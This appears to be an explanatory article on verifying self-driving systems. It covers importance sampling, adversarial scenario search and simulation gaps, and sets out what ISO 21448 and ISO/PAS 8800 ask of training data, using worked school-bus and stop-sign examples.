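Simulation can do more than replay ordinary driving. It can present a rare situation thousands of times and then correct the result for how seldom the situation occurs. The technique is called importance sampling. A tester draws N scenarios from an artificial mix and estimates the failure rate on the road as

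p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, f is how often that scenario occurs on real roads, and g is how often it occurs in the test. The fraction f/g reduces the weight of failures in scenarios that the test has made more common.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, the bus extends its stop arm when the car is already very close. The car wrongly passes in 20 per cent of these cases and never otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.02 per cent. A tester simulates 1,000 encounters, makes the stop arm extend late in half of them, and sees about 100 failures. To correct for the extra late stop arms, the tester weights each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is 0.02 per cent. If late stop arms appeared at their natural frequency, the tester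 would need about 500,000 runs to see as many failures.

The estimate is only as accurate as f. If the developer estimated the frequency of late stop arms from three cases in 3,000 recorded encounters, the true frequency could plausibly be from a fifth of that figure to nearly three times as high. The estimated failure rate would be wrong by the same factor, and more simulation would not reduce the error.

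Importance sampling can also miss failures where the tester didn't expect them. Suppose the car also fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because a lorry hides the bus. The true failure rate is then about 0.12 per cent, six times the estimate. The 500 ordinary encounters in the test have a 61 per cent chance of including no such failure, and the tester would then report 0.02 per cent with apparently good precision. If one such failure occurred, its weight of almost 2 would raise the estimate to 0.22 per cent.

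### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for scenarios in which the car fails. A program starts with a scene, such as a bus stopping ahead, and measures how close the car comes to failing. It then changes the bus's timing, the car's approach speed or the position of a parked lorry, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to failing, and repeats the process.

A search program that chooses difficult runs can find a failure in a few hundred runs when random testing would need millions. The failure is useful even if nobody knows how common it is, because engineers can examine its cause, look for similar recordings to add to the training data, or choose a better sampling distribution g for importance sampling. But the search doesn't measure the failure rate. If it produces 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the car doesn't necessarily fail in 4 per cent of encounters, because the program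 chose those runs for their difficulty.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret too. The car may be safe, the search may have got stuck, or the failure may depend on something the program couldn't change. A search that varies only the bus's speed and position can't reveal that the car ignores a stop arm covered in snow.

Searches also tend to find failures that could happen only in the simulator. A search may produce a child who runs at 15 metres per second, or place the car where image errors in a reconstructed scene make a bus disappear. Limits on the scenarios can exclude a child that fast, but limits that are too tight also exclude strange events that do happen.

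### Gaps between simulation and the road

Simulator results depend on the car behaving there as it would on the road. If a rendered stop arm is easier to see than a real one, the simulated failure rate will be too low, whether the tester draws scenarios at random or searches for them. Topan and colleagues measure some of the difference between the simulator and the road by rerunning real drives, and they want it tracked separately for each safety claim. But most real drives are uneventful, so a simulator can reproduce them well and still be wrong about the second before a collision, where few recordings are available for comparison.

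Simulator tests leave out some situations. The framework suggests taking rare scenarios from research literature and national crash databases, but those databases mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers. Some of the CARLA models swerved because a navigation point lay in the next lane, which human drivers don't do.

Suppose the simulated scenarios cover 99.9 per cent of real encounters with school buses, and the car handles them all correctly. If it always failed in the remaining 0.1 per cent, its failure rate on the road would be 0.1 per cent, which is well within a limit of 1 per cent but ten times a limit of 0.01 per cent. The rarer the failure a developer wants to exclude, the more meeting the limit depends on situations nobody thought to simulate. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other methods alongside road tests, but they expect some uncertainty to remain until the cars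 are in public use.

### What the standards require of training data

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a camera can't see well enough or a designer overlooked a situation. Developers who follow it must reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios until what remains is acceptable. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI. UL, a company that sells safety certification, gives the example of a car that meets a kind of animal missing from its training data.

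ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse their datasets for shortcomings that could make the system unsafe, and to prevent those shortcomings or reduce their effects (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). They must also link each requirement on the data to a safety requirement on the AI system.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers can do the analysis. In one method, they apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For school buses, an engineer might use "no" to check whether the recordings include any extended stop arms, "less" to check whether too few show an arm extended late, and "wrong" to check whether some drivers passed illegally. The engineer would then filter out or relabel any recordings of illegal passing.

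They also list properties that a dataset should have, including completeness and independence, though none of these measures how the trained car drives. A set with no night-time images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Putting neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and test sets breaks independence, because the model is then tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

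Hawkins works through the example of a stop-sign detector, starting with about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, reduce the number of speed-limit signs, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and add artificial rain. This curation is thorough, but it covers only perception, and a car that detects every stop sign could still roll through them.

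Even the detection requirement could be met by a detector that always misses certain signs. It calls for correct detection in 95 per cent of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. If each sign appeared in the same number of frames, a detector that recognised 19 signs in every frame and a twentieth in none would meet it. If the missed sign is always one behind a branch, the car has a rare, repeatable fault that does not show in the average.

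ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test the system even if they have curated its training data. Hawkins lists separate requirements to verify that the AI system meets its safety requirements, to look for unintended behaviour, and to confirm that the requirements still hold once the system is part of the vehicle. In his example, people who did not develop the model create the verification data. Evidence of careful filtering can support a safety case alongside these tests. ISO 21448 also concerns the risk from the system's behaviour, which a developer can't determine from a clean dataset alone.

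Neither approach gives a general number of clean miles. According to ISO, the aim of ISO/PAS 8800 is a convincing case for the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed rules on how to reach an acceptably low remaining risk, so developers have to make an argument for each project. It also covers retraining and revalidating systems after release. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

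Topan and colleagues report that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety planning and test strategy for NVIDIA's driverless-car system against both documents. An assessment of plans can show that a company intends to run the right tests, but not that filtering has made the cars safer.

Topan and colleagues' framework also uses a clause of the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, together with an annex to the UN rules on driver assistance, to structure the case that a simulator is credible enough for a particular safety claim. This use of the rules concerns the tools for testing a finished system and does not establish what, if anything, the regulation requires of the training data.
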